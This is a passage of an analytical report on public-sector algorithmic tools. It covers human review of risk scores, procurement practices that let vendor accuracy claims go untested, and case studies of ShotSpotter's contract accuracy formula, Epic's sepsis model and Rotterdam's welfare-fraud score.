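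Scores that were too high caused more trouble. Workers investigated 57% of the cases given the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases with the label. Below the highest scores, they treated inflated scores much like correct ones. Some of these investigations may have been justified, since most wrong scores were close to the right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of sentencing errors in Maryland that found the reverse. Judges in that study tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh and, for violent offences, to accept ones that were mistakenly lenient. Perhaps reviewers look hardest for the error they would most regret. For a hotline worker, that is probably leaving a child in danger, but for a fraud investigator the answer is not obvious.

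De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded because they knew what the caller had said, could look up family records that were often correct where the tool's inputs were wrong, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New recruits without that experience might do worse. The tool also did not explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have discouraged workers from checking the original records. Spatola cites an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the output.

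A buyer of a fraud classifier should not expect the same results. Hotline workers decide what to do about every report, including those with low scores, so they caught cases that the tool had underrated. A fraud team that receives only flagged claims cannot catch the ones the tool wrongly leaves unflagged. The hotline workers also corrected individual cases but apparently did not discover the fault that affected them all, so even an agency with good reviewers has to monitor the tool as a whole.

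For flagged cases, a simple formula shows how much review can achieve:

odds that a pursued flag is correct = odds that any flag is correct × (share of correct flags pursued / share of false flags pursued)

In the earlier example of 10,000 benefit claims, the tool flagged 190 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones. If reviewers pursued 71% of the correct flags and 57% of the false ones, as the hotline workers did, they would investigate 135 fraudulent claimants and 279 honest ones. Precision would rise only from 28% to 33%, and the agency would drop 55 fraudulent claims while sparing 211 honest people. These rates come from a very different decision, and an honest claimant may be easier to clear than a family with a borderline risk score. But most of the people under investigation would be innocent unless reviewers pursued correct flags at more than about two and a half times the rate of false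 ones.

### Whether requiring a reviewer makes things worse

The false sense of security that Green fears causes harm before anyone reviews a case, because requiring a reviewer makes a controversial tool look legitimate and lets the agency adopt it without resolving the problems behind the controversy. When the tool's errors affect the public, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision. This benefits the vendor, whose claim of objectivity can help sell the product while the buyer's staff take responsibility for its mistakes.

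The childcare benefits scandal fits this account quite well. Tax officials checked the flagged applications by hand and could ask applicants for more information. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, the Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory, so the reviewers added to the tool's bias when they should have corrected it.

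Workload makes the problem worse. Green told the Financial Times that people who oversee algorithms often have many cases and little time, according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). A required review may then last only a few seconds per case. Human review still appeals to legislators. Spatola lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the US states strengthening their rules on public-sector AI with measures such as impact assessments and human review.

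The best evidence against Green comes from Allegheny County. Without human reviewers, the county would have used wrong scores to decide which families to investigate, and would have ignored many cases that turned out to need help. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people should still be able to overrule such tools, because software faults are always possible and every statistical model makes some mistakes.

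This is a good answer to the claim that reviewers are useless. It is less effective against Green's point about legitimacy, because reviewers who catch some errors can still lend credibility to a tool that the agency should never have bought. The two positions also overlap. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their proposed form of human oversight works, and Allegheny County could now offer some. The remaining dispute is over who has to provide the proof, since most current rules presume that review works.

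The evidence supports Green on that question. Success in Allegheny County depended on experienced staff, independent records and a duty to look at every case. A rule that only requires "a human in the loop" guarantees none of these, since an agency could comply by giving a new recruit a score and an approval button.

### What the reviewers knew about the tool

None of these studies compared reviewers who had read a vendor's objectivity claim with reviewers who had not. In the simulator, every student with the aid received the same warning that it could fail. The hotline study compared correct scores with wrong ones and did not examine what workers had heard about the tool's quality.

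The Dutch participants read that the score was 95% accurate, yet about nine in ten overrode it. If they had taken that figure at face value, they would probably have followed the score more often. This suggests that an accuracy claim has little influence on a reviewer who can see good evidence against it. But everyone read the same figure, and perhaps even fewer would have followed the score without it. Yin and colleagues found that stated accuracy did influence people who judged speed dates, though those people had no written evaluation by someone who knew the couple.

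Only Skitka's study of imaginary emergencies varied what people read about a tool's reliability, and the effect was large. Students followed the computer more when its stated reliability was higher, and did the same with the gauges. This is sensible if the numbers are right. However, caseworkers may have a vendor's figure for the tool and none for their own judgement. They may also misread the vendor's figure. In the benefits example, a caseworker who took "95% accurate" to mean that 95% of flags are correct would dismiss doubts that were usually justified.

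## How the buying process lets a claim stand in for a test

A vendor makes its claims about accuracy while the agency is deciding whether to buy, which is also when the agency can most easily ask for proof. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, most of them in IT or innovation departments, about how their cities buy AI. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves, and all seven bought it under rules that also cover pencils and school buses. The rules require officials to compare prices but seldom require anyone to measure how often a product is wrong.

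### From the need to the shortlist

A purchase starts when a department describes what it needs, which is its first chance to plan a test. For example, an agency looking for benefit fraud could state the highest false positive rate it will accept on the benefit claims it handles. *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges* (Autio, Cummings and colleagues, 2023), based on interviews with 11 US federal and state officials, reports that officials often list software features instead, and copy many of them from vendors' descriptions. Eight of the 11 said that a poor fit between the product and the problem was one of the biggest difficulties in buying AI. If the requirements repeat a vendor's wording, that vendor's product will meet them even if it performs badly.

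The city then publishes a solicitation, often a request for proposals, and vendors reply in writing. IT staff typically check whether the software is secure, easy to use and compatible with the city's other systems. Johnson and colleagues found that they did not usually ask whether it works on data like the city's, because buyers of ordinary software tend to assume it is "programmed correctly". That assumption is reasonable for a payroll system, where a wrong tax calculation is a bug the vendor can fix, but a classifier with no bugs can still flag one honest claimant in twenty.

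The buyer next scores the proposals. A procurement specialist whom Johnson and colleagues call Liz showed them how her city had scored an earlier IT purchase. Ten employees gave each proposal between 1 and 15 points on several criteria, such as the project plan and the qualifications of the vendor's team. They then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. Before the demonstration, evaluators have only the vendors' own words to score. Suppose one vendor reports a measured false positive rate of 5%, and the evaluators, unsure whether that is good, give it 9 points for performance. If a rival writes "industry-leading accuracy" and gets 12, it gains three points by leaving out the number, which could decide a close contest.

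The demonstration would be a weak test even if the vendor picked the files at random. A tool that wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants has a 60% chance of making no mistakes on ten honest files. A tool that wrongly flags 10% still has a 35% chance. If the vendor chooses the files, a perfect run is even less informative.

Sales staff also use these meetings to teach officials what AI can do. Johnson and colleagues found that the sales demonstrations strongly influenced how cities understood a product's benefits and risks, and that vendors left out basic information unless someone asked. One team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might give false answers, and a member recalled that inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation".

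### Signing first and testing later

The cities in the study had to negotiate and sign a contract before they could use systems behind a vendor's paywall, so they could test those systems on their own cases only after agreeing to pay. After the product caused harm, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. One city struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

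Buyers can test vendors' claims instead of relying on them. Chile's national digital agency does this in an internal "sandbox" before full deployment, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk "expensive failures" without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*. Some US cities have started adding contract terms that let them monitor and audit a system's performance, though these terms help only if the cities use them.

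By the time a contract comes up for renewal, the city should have its best evidence, a record of how the classifier performed on the city's own cases. Vendors often did not supply this record. Four of the 19 employees said they evaluated products themselves, including a gunshot detection system whose vendor gave no guidance on how to assess it. Seven thought monitoring and audits were the vendor's job, but a vendor has little reason to report bad results to a customer who is deciding whether to renew.

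A contract can also grow without anyone reassessing quality. *City Contracts* (Wong, Palmer and Wysong, 2026), an audit of purchasing in Berkeley, California, found that amended service contracts that had started below the threshold for council approval grew by an average of $218,026 each without competition. The audit covered purchases in general, so it doesn't show how often this happens with AI, but the same rules would apply to a classifier.

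Even a buyer that finds a problem may be unable to fix it. Contracts generally bar customers from changing a vendor's model, so they can only adjust its outputs. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) imitated those restrictions in *Fairness Theatre*, using a research model and 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario. The model predicted which students would finish their programmes, and the researchers tried six ways of making its outputs fairer. The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities, and two of the six favoured groups that were already better off.

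In the college study, McConvey and colleagues could measure the errors in each group without seeing inside the model. They needed only the model's scores, the students' demographic groups and a record of who had finished. A vendor's secrecy about its design is therefore a poor reason for a buyer to skip a local test, although it makes a bad result harder to act on.

### Purchases that skip the steps

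Many purchases never go through this process. City employees can usually buy anything below a certain price with a government purchasing card, without a solicitation or a negotiated contract. Olivia, a procurement director, told Johnson and colleagues that such thresholds "triage risk" by treating the most expensive projects as the riskiest. But price is a bad guide to the harm a classifier can do. A cheap subscription classifier that sorts 10,000 benefit claims can lead to as many false accusations as a million-dollar system.

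Cities can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated. This saves time, but the buyer often accepts the terms unchanged, and any test the first government ran was on its own residents. A tool that was accurate enough there may have much lower precision in a city with less fraud.

Donated software can avoid scrutiny. In 2018 the public learned that New Orleans police had been using software from the US company Palantir to predict where to send officers. Because Palantir had donated it, the deal did not trigger the usual checks, such as a debate and vote in the city council (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025, *Want Accountable AI in Government?*). Vendors have also added AI features to products that cities were already paying for, sometimes without telling staff.

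Whether anyone notices a cheap purchase depends on the city. Adrian, an IT director, told the researchers that his department had trouble learning of such purchases before they happened. In another city, a central review covers anything that involves a company, including gifts. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside formal solicitations. Their interviews make this plausible, but the researchers did not count purchases, so the true share could be quite different. Buying without competition is at least common in Berkeley, where the audit found that the city signed 94 contracts of all kinds, worth $43 million, without documented competition in fiscal year 2024.

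When a city buys a classifier on a purchasing card, the vendor's website may be the only account of its accuracy that anyone in the city government has read.

### A form with 23 questions

The AI FactSheet, the disclosure form mentioned earlier, came out of frustration with vendors who were hesitant to answer questions from San José's staff about privacy and their use of data. Officials elsewhere had the same trouble, and about 50 agencies met in November 2023 to start what became the GovAI Coalition, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* page. The coalition says the form captures the "nutrition facts" of an AI system.

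Unlike a food label, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has no fixed units. It has questions about the test data, the product's biases and any independent study of its accuracy. Vendors must state their "current level of performance" and the metrics they use, but they choose those metrics themselves and answer in free text.

Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems* includes a sample form for a fictitious company whose product classifies sounds. The form names the test data and gives two main results, a mean average precision of 0.357 and an area under the curve of 0.968. Both are standard measures with a perfect score of 1, so a vendor could make the same product look much better by reporting only the second than by reporting only the first. A buyer can't work out from either figure how many false alarms to expect at a given threshold.

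Vendors' real answers were much worse than the sample answer. Kuehnert and colleagues studied 39 forms and found that 21 had no performance results. Of those 21, 18 named a measure, such as "accuracy", but gave no number for it. Some vendors that did give figures reported business benefits, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". None of the reported evaluations used public data, so a buyer could not repeat a test or compare two vendors on the same cases.

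Kuehnert and colleagues also graded the forms on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group. Sixteen forms got the top grade for explaining the product's purpose and limits, but none got it for evaluation and testing. One of the better answers on testing came from the vendor of an office chatbot, which reported a precision of 79.5% against a target of 90% but did not explain how it had measured precision.

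The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies to find out why. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, so a form may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Vendors also worried that competitors could use public records laws to obtain whatever they told a government, and one described its methods as "our edge". Some vendors are integrators, which build and sell products on top of another company's model, and they cannot describe training data they have never seen.

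These explanations account well for vague answers about methods and training data, but less well for missing error rates. A competitor learns little from a false positive rate, and an integrator can test its finished product without knowing how someone else trained the underlying model. A likelier reason is that a truthful figure of 79.5% looks poor in a registry next to a rival's "high accuracy". As long as buyers accept that phrase, a vendor that publishes the number is at a disadvantage.

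Kuehnert and colleagues still think the form is useful for starting a conversation. One official described a vendor that answered imperfectly but in good faith because it "felt safe in the relationship". The two sides then worked together to improve the system. Another vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review. That is a poor answer, but an official can follow it up by asking who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the tool. The researchers advise agencies to combine the form with audits, pilots or tests, and advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone.

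The argument is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The interviewees came from organisations involved with the coalition or from agencies evaluating AI, so they were probably more open to dialogue than most. Kuehnert and colleagues also did not follow purchases to see how often buyers got an error rate by asking further questions. Such a conversation needs an official who notices that the error rate is missing, and many agencies have no such person.

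### Whether buyers believe the claim or cannot test it

Scrutiny may be weak because buyers believe what vendors tell them and see no need for a test. Or buyers may have doubts but lack the skill, authority or bargaining power to act on them.

Some testimony supports the first explanation. All 11 officials interviewed by Autio and colleagues warned against relying too much on AI or falsely believing that every system is accurate, objective and fair. Some looked harder at requests from colleagues who knew little about AI because they expected those colleagues to be overconfident. But most of the 11 knew the technology well and were describing other people's beliefs. The assumption that software is "programmed correctly" is also a belief, but buyers held it before any vendor pitched them a classifier.

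The evidence that buyers lack skill is more direct. Jennifer, who manages a privacy programme in a large city, told Johnson and colleagues that her department asks vendors for figures such as R-squared but does not know which values are good. She said someone needs the technical knowledge to judge what is acceptable "in terms of accuracy, error rates, thresholds". R-squared measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model accounts for, so even with an excellent value, she would not know how many honest people a fraud classifier would flag. A former federal employee told Autio and colleagues that nine times out of ten, government offices lack the data and tools to evaluate AI.

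Jennifer cannot look up how much error to accept either, because the existing guidance deliberately leaves that decision to each city. This is reasonable because a wrong flag does more harm in a fraud investigation than in a plan for clearing snow. But it leaves the hardest judgement to officials who have told researchers they cannot make it.

Other officials knew what to ask but didn't get answers. Vendors often cited intellectual property when they refused to fill in a FactSheet or answer questions in a solicitation. Three of the 19 employees reported that vendors had denied requests for accuracy figures broken down by group, which a city would need to check a claim that a tool is unbiased. Bargaining power is also a problem in Britain. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work on public-sector AI. One said that councils were "sort of at the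 mercy of vendors", and another said that only a very small number of specialist companies serve them. A council with only one realistic supplier cannot credibly threaten to buy elsewhere.

The clearest case of a buyer enforcing its requirements involves Rebecca, an IT director in a medium-sized city. A vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". Her city council's policy made an AI review compulsory and treated this answer as unacceptable, so she refused to buy the product. In other cities, reviewers had no power over the final decision, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. Rebecca could reject a missing number without statistical expertise because she had the authority to say no, which costs a city much less to provide than a team of data scientists. However, the city still did not get an error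 rate, and she too thought that the vendor was responsible for monitoring a product after purchase.

The interviews support the second explanation more strongly. Officials repeatedly had doubts and asked reasonable questions, but either could not interpret the answers or could not stop the purchase. If belief were the only cause, the interviews would contain few such doubts.

However, the choice of interviewees favours this conclusion. Both American studies of city purchasing relied heavily on people whose job is to question technology, and who may find it easier to tell a researcher that they lacked power than that a salesperson fooled them. When a reviewer objected and the city bought the product anyway, somebody more senior had overruled or ignored the objection. That person may have believed the vendor, or may have wanted the product before the end of the budget year, and the reviewer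 could put either down to their own lack of authority.

An objectivity claim could also affect a purchase that nobody involved has much faith in. An official who cannot test a product still has to write something under "performance" in the file, and can copy the vendor's description. Researchers could check how often the only evidence of accuracy in purchasing records is a sentence from the vendor's proposal.

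## How a vendor's accuracy figure is calculated

The ShotSpotter system detects gunfire by sound. Its maker, the US company SoundThinking (called ShotSpotter until 2023), places microphones high above city streets. When at least three of them pick up a sudden bang, software locates its source and filters out noises that are clearly not gunshots. A company employee then listens to the recording, normally for less than a minute, and either dismisses it or sends the police an alert.

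The company has advertised an accuracy of 97%. In June 2023, the system scored above 90% under the company's contract with the New York City Police Department (NYPD), but officers who answered its alerts that month confirmed a shooting only 13% of the time. The three figures differ because they measure different things, not because anyone miscalculated.

### Errors that customers report

When a police department thinks ShotSpotter has made a mistake, it can tell the company, which investigates and decides whether an error occurred. The advertised accuracy is in effect 100% minus the percentage of errors the company confirms. The main support for this figure is Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which ShotSpotter commissioned. Edgeworth examined the records for 672,496 alerts from 2019 to 2021 and calculated an accuracy of 97.69%. Clients had reported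 that there was no gunfire for 0.36% of alerts.

An alert that nobody complains about counts as a success. A real gunshot that the microphones missed lowers the figure only if the police hear about it some other way and tell the company.

Edgeworth recognised that some departments might rarely report errors, so it ran two checks. It first removed the tenth of clients that reported least often, which lowered the accuracy for 2019 from 97.39% to 96.65%, the largest drop in any year. It then put these clients back and assumed that they had reported as often as the client at the 10th percentile, and that every extra report was a genuine error. Accuracy again fell by less than 1%.

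These checks show that the accuracy figure is not inflated by a few departments failing to report false alarms. But both checks compare departments with one another, so they would miss underreporting common to all of them. If every department reported only one false alarm in twenty, reporting rates would look similar everywhere and Edgeworth's checks would detect no problem, yet the true number of false alarms would be twenty times the recorded number. Edgeworth also checked that its data were complete, but it did so by comparing the company's monthly scorecards with the company's own underlying records.

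Departments probably under-report errors. Officers who reach a street corner and find nothing cannot tell whether the alert was wrong, so they have no definite error to report. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022), in *The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter*, point out that Chicago police found no evidence of a gun crime after 45,620 of 50,176 alerts in 2020 and early 2021. Those alerts affected the company's accuracy figure only if police reported them to the company as errors. In New York, police classified 5% of alerts in June 2023 as unfounded, about 14 times the rate that Edgeworth found across all clients. It is not fair to compare one month in one city with three earlier years across all clients, but such a large gap is hard to explain if clients report most of the false alarms they know about.

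The company also promises customers at least 90% accuracy. According to the ABA Journal's *Public defenders say modified ShotSpotter coordinates were used to implicate client*, a company employee testified in 2017 that this guarantee "was put together by our sales and marketing department, not our engineers". ShotSpotter (2021) later denied that its accuracy rates were a product of marketing, saying the 97% was "derived directly from police department reports". Both statements can be true, since the 90% is a promise and the 97% comes from counting complaints. Neither figure comes from testing the system on sounds already known to be gunshots or something else.

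### New York's formula

The NYPD wrote a performance standard into its contract when it renewed in 2021, and the target has applied since March 2022. The company must detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers, leaving out silenced weapons and small calibres, and locate each incident to within 25 metres. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, gives the formula for the score:

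contract score = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

To measure detection, one would put detected shootings on the top line. This formula has alerts there, including alerts for fireworks. If *T* is the number of true alerts, *F* the number of false ones and *M* the number of shootings missed or wrongly dismissed, then:

contract score = (*T* + *F*) / (*T* + *F* + *M*)

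share of shootings detected = *T* / (*T* + *M*)

As *F* grows, the contract score rises towards 100%, but the share of shootings detected does not change. To reach 90%, the company needs nine alerts for every missed or dismissed shooting, regardless of what triggered the alerts.

In January 2022 ShotSpotter sent 102 alerts in Manhattan, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed two. Its score was 102 / 122, or 84%, which was below the target, though the target was not yet in force. If the company had sent another 100 alerts that month, all of them false, the score would have been 202 / 222, or 91%, and the system would have passed without detecting any more shootings. Even 78 more false alerts would have been enough to pass.

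SoundThinking's analysts have seconds to judge ambiguous sounds, and the contract penalises missed gunfire but not false alerts. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) describes this as a significant incentive to over-report. That does not mean the company sends false alerts on purpose, and a customer tired of pointless callouts might leave. SoundThinking answered that its New York contracts contain financial penalties for poor performance, but these penalties depend on the same formula. If a borough scores below 90% in at least two months of a quarter, the NYPD receives a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees.

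Manhattan fell short of the standard in eight months of 2022, and the NYPD used this clause to deduct credits for two quarters. The company attributed the shortfall partly to noise and dense buildings. The NYPD had a written standard, received monthly results and enforced the penalty, but it had no measure of false alarms.

The formula also counts an alert as a success without any confirmation, but counts a shooting as missed only once the police have confirmed it. SoundThinking (2024) cites a police estimate that 75% to 80% of gunfire in New York goes unreported to 911 to explain why officers cannot confirm most alerts. If that estimate is right, however, many of the shots that ShotSpotter misses must also go unrecorded. If the 20 known failures in Manhattan in January 2022 were a quarter of the real total, the score would have been 102 / 182, or 56%. This is only a rough illustration, because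 the police are more likely to hear about a shooting when somebody gets hurt.

### What officers found in June 2023

The auditors took the NYPD's own tracking records and counted what officers had found after each alert in June 2023.

| Result of the first investigation | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded (firecrackers, for example) | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
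| Total | 940 | 100% |

Officers spent about 427 hours investigating the unfounded and unconfirmed alerts. In the eight months the auditors sampled from 2022 and 2023, between 8% and 20% of alerts were confirmed as shootings. Brooklyn Defender Services (BDS), a public defenders' organisation that campaigns against the system, obtained the NYPD's records for March 2015 to August 2024 and found that police had confirmed 16.57% of 75,266 alerts.

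The NYPD and SoundThinking both object that an unconfirmed alert is not a proven false alarm. The police told the auditors that a revolver leaves no casings on the ground and that casings from a shot fired in a car may stay in the car. At night, officers often cannot get footage from private cameras. The police may also find evidence later, although the NYPD does not track how often. SoundThinking adds that shooters tend to run away and that witnesses often refuse to talk. It attached recordings of what it considers obvious gunfire from alerts that the police never confirmed.

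Precision in June 2023 was 13% if every unconfirmed alert was false, and 95% (893 of 940) if every one was real gunfire. The police records alone cannot narrow that range. In a 2025 statement, the comptroller, Brad Lander, said that alerts sent officers to car backfires and other loud noises "nearly 87 percent of the time". He was counting every alert without a confirmed shooting as a false alarm, including the 771 whose cause is unknown.

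But the objection also weakens the company's own figures, because an unconfirmed alert is not a proven success. The contract formula still counts it as one, and the 97% figure does too unless a client complains.

BDS found that alerts rise by 200% to 250% around the Fourth of July and by 175% to 375% around New Year's Eve, and that police confirm a smaller share of them on those dates. Fireworks are the obvious explanation, although some people also fire guns to celebrate. Many of the unconfirmed alerts around those holidays are therefore probably false, but this is weaker evidence about the rest of the year. SoundThinking's recordings show that some unconfirmed alerts are probably gunfire, but the company chose the recordings. A random sample judged by independent listeners would be much more informative.

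SoundThinking's *Misinformation in the NYC Comptroller's Report* also argues that the NYPD is sophisticated and "wouldn't waste precious time and dollars" on a system that produced mostly false positives. This treats the customer's decision to buy as evidence of accuracy. The decision would be reasonable evidence if the NYPD had first measured how often alerts were false, but the auditors found that the department had the data to calculate a confirmation rate and did not do so. Another city that relied on New York's judgement would therefore be relying on a decision made without that measurement.

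The police also value ShotSpotter for speed, which accuracy figures don't measure. Auditors found that in June 2023, officers reached alerts an average of 1 minute 38 seconds faster than they reached 911 reports of outdoor shots. Public data had implied a difference of about five minutes, but those data also included 911 calls about robberies and other emergencies. The NYPD thinks the real advantage is bigger than the auditors found, because people hesitate before calling 911.

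Starting from known shootings also avoids the problem of unconfirmed alerts. Reporters at South Side Weekly and Type Investigations checked whether each outdoor gun crime that Chicago police recorded in ShotSpotter's coverage area between January 2023 and August 2024 had an alert within half a mile and one hour. About 78% did, and the monthly figure never exceeded 86%. Chicago's contract also required 90%. Extra false alerts could raise this figure only if they happened to fall near a real shooting.

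The company called the reporters' data selective and misleading. It said Chicago police had never found it in breach, even though the city would have gained financially from doing so. The reporters could not rule out silenced weapons, but these are rare in street shootings. Their generous matching rule would, if anything, have made the system look more accurate than it was. Their method covers only gunfire that the police already knew about, so it does not measure false alarms.

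### The renewal

The auditors recommended that the NYPD not renew the contract in December 2024 without a more thorough evaluation. The NYPD disagreed and said it could not complete one in time. In February 2025 Lander declined to register a renewal, but only for procedural reasons, one of which was that it included an optional extra year that city rules did not allow. SoundThinking said the police had asked for that year.

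Two weeks later SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. It described ShotSpotter as "effective, accurate, and unbiased" and reported an average monthly accuracy rate of 94% for 2024. This is presumably the contract score, since the same paragraph describes the company's obligation as a "90% accuracy rate". Under the contract, 90% is a target for detecting gunfire, and the formula is such that false alarms raise the score. Someone who reads "accuracy" in a press release will probably assume that nine in ten alerts are correct.

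The NYPD's policy *ShotSpotter* (2026) describes how company analysts review sounds but gives no accuracy or error rate. The department updated the policy in February 2026 to comply with the city's surveillance law. In March, the company's chief executive said the city's budget framework for the next fiscal year left the agreement "fully intact", according to MarketBeat. The renewal period runs until December 2027.

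Chicago, by contrast, switched the system off in September 2024. On the same day, the city began looking for technology that could detect incidents with "95% accuracy". Lum (2026) reports in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* that the city still had no replacement by November 2026, and that the council gave the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay. Under New York's formula, a vendor could meet a 95% requirement with 19 alerts for every missed shooting, although 95% sounds stricter than New York's 90%.

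### A sepsis alarm

Hospitals have had similar trouble with the sepsis model from Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records. The model scores patients on their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so that staff can treat them early. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

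*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model's area under the curve was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. A different threshold would change the numbers of alerts and missed cases, but not the area under the curve, which is calculated across all thresholds.

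Part of the gap probably comes from how each side decided who had sepsis and when it began. Epic had relied on billing codes and the time when clinicians began treatment, whereas the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The timing matters because when a doctor suspects sepsis and orders tests or antibiotics, those orders go into the patient's record. A model that uses the record can learn from the orders and "predict" sepsis that the doctor already suspects.

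Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this effect at the same hospital in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. When they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, the area under the curve was 0.87, better than Epic's own figure. For the same model, it fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only scores from before the first order for a blood culture. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.87, although 0.53 is the relevant figure for a hospital that wants an early warning.

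According to a 2022 report by the health news outlet STAT, Epic later adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. These changes address the main criticisms, but the Michigan results do not measure the newer version's accuracy. Each hospital that trains the model on its own patients will also have a slightly different product, with its own error rates.

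### The choices behind any accuracy figure

An accuracy figure depends on which cases are counted. The company's error process excludes gunfire indoors, outside the coverage area or from small-calibre weapons. This is fair for a system not built to detect such gunfire, but exclusions can change a result considerably. The reporters in Chicago found no alert for about 22% of outdoor gun crimes, and for about 30% when they counted only those in which somebody was shot. The figure was 41% for Chicago police's own list of fatal and nonfatal shootings in the coverage area, perhaps because that list included indoor shootings.

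The true answers used to calculate accuracy come from imperfect evidence, such as a complaint, a shell casing or a billing code. A buyer should ask what the vendor does with cases where the truth is unknown, because these made up 82% of alerts in New York. The buyer should also ask who settles disputes, since SoundThinking, for example, decides whether an error reported by a police department counts.

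Michigan's sepsis threshold was a score that anyone could look up, but ShotSpotter's is partly the judgement of an analyst listening through headphones, so it can drift without anyone changing a setting. If analysts became more willing to call a bang a gunshot, the system would miss less gunfire and send more false alarms, and both changes would improve its contract score.

An average of 97% across all clients doesn't show how accurate the system is in any one place. In Manhattan, accuracy fell below 90% in 30 of the 41 months up to December 2022. The average also doesn't support the claim that the system is "unbiased". BDS calculated that Black New Yorkers live in police precincts with 93% more unconfirmed alerts than the city average. The NYPD says it requests coverage where shootings are most common, and the auditors found that the sensors' locations broadly match this. But even with the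 same error rate everywhere, the system would send more officers to false alarms in the neighbourhoods with the most sensors. Neither Edgeworth nor the NYPD has published an error rate by neighbourhood or race.

Matthews and colleagues recommend IEEE 1012, a software engineering standard that requires testers to be independent of the developer in their methods, management and budget. Edgeworth was a separate company and did its own calculations, but SoundThinking paid for the work and supplied the data, including its verdict on each reported error. Matthews and colleagues would also rule out police departments as testers, because they share the vendor's interest in having courts accept the evidence. That may be too strict for a buyer's own checks, since the Michigan researchers worked for an institution that used Epic's model and still published a result that embarrassed both the institution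 and Epic.

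## Four public purchases compared

A measured error rate protects people only if the buyer acts on it, and public agencies have responded to bad results very differently. Rotterdam suspended a welfare-fraud score after several years of use, and Amsterdam dropped a similar model after a pilot. American schools mostly kept weapon scanners that a regulator alleged were failing, and British police went back to a face-search setting they knew was biased. The four cases can be compared by what someone claimed for the tool, what the buyer checked, who found the errors and what the buyer then did.

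### Rotterdam's fraud score

Accenture promised Rotterdam that its model would produce "unbiased citizen outcomes". From 2017, the city used the model to decide which of its 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model used 315 facts and opinions about each person, including age, language skills and the length of their last relationship. It combined the results of 500 small decision trees into a score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. Some only had to send in bank statements, while investigators reportedly went into other people's homes and counted their toothbrushes.

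The model learned from people the city had already investigated. About half of them had broken a rule, deliberately or not, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Caseworkers had picked some of them because of anonymous tips or because the city was looking into a particular group, so the model partly learned who had attracted suspicion. Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom behind the work by Braun and colleagues, found only 52 people under 27 in the data and calculated that a representative dataset would have included about 880. Age nevertheless affected the score more than any other input.

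The city did check accuracy, and found the model 50% better than random selection. If that means 50% more rule-breakers per investigation, 1,000 investigations would find about 315 rule-breakers instead of 210, and almost 700 of the people investigated would still have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing". This is a little harsh, since 105 extra cases are a real gain, but the city was collecting very personal information to get it.

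Bias got less attention. Rotterdam's code included a script to test whether the riskiest tenth contained too many people of one gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Staff may have skipped the test because they believed Accenture's promise, or they may not have known about the script, since the city's handbook for data scientists didn't mention it.

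The Rotterdam Court of Audit, which reviews the city's spending and policies, warned that inputs such as fluency in Dutch could lead to discrimination. The city says its own assessments also found bias. It changed the inputs four times, could not remove the bias, and suspended the model in 2021.

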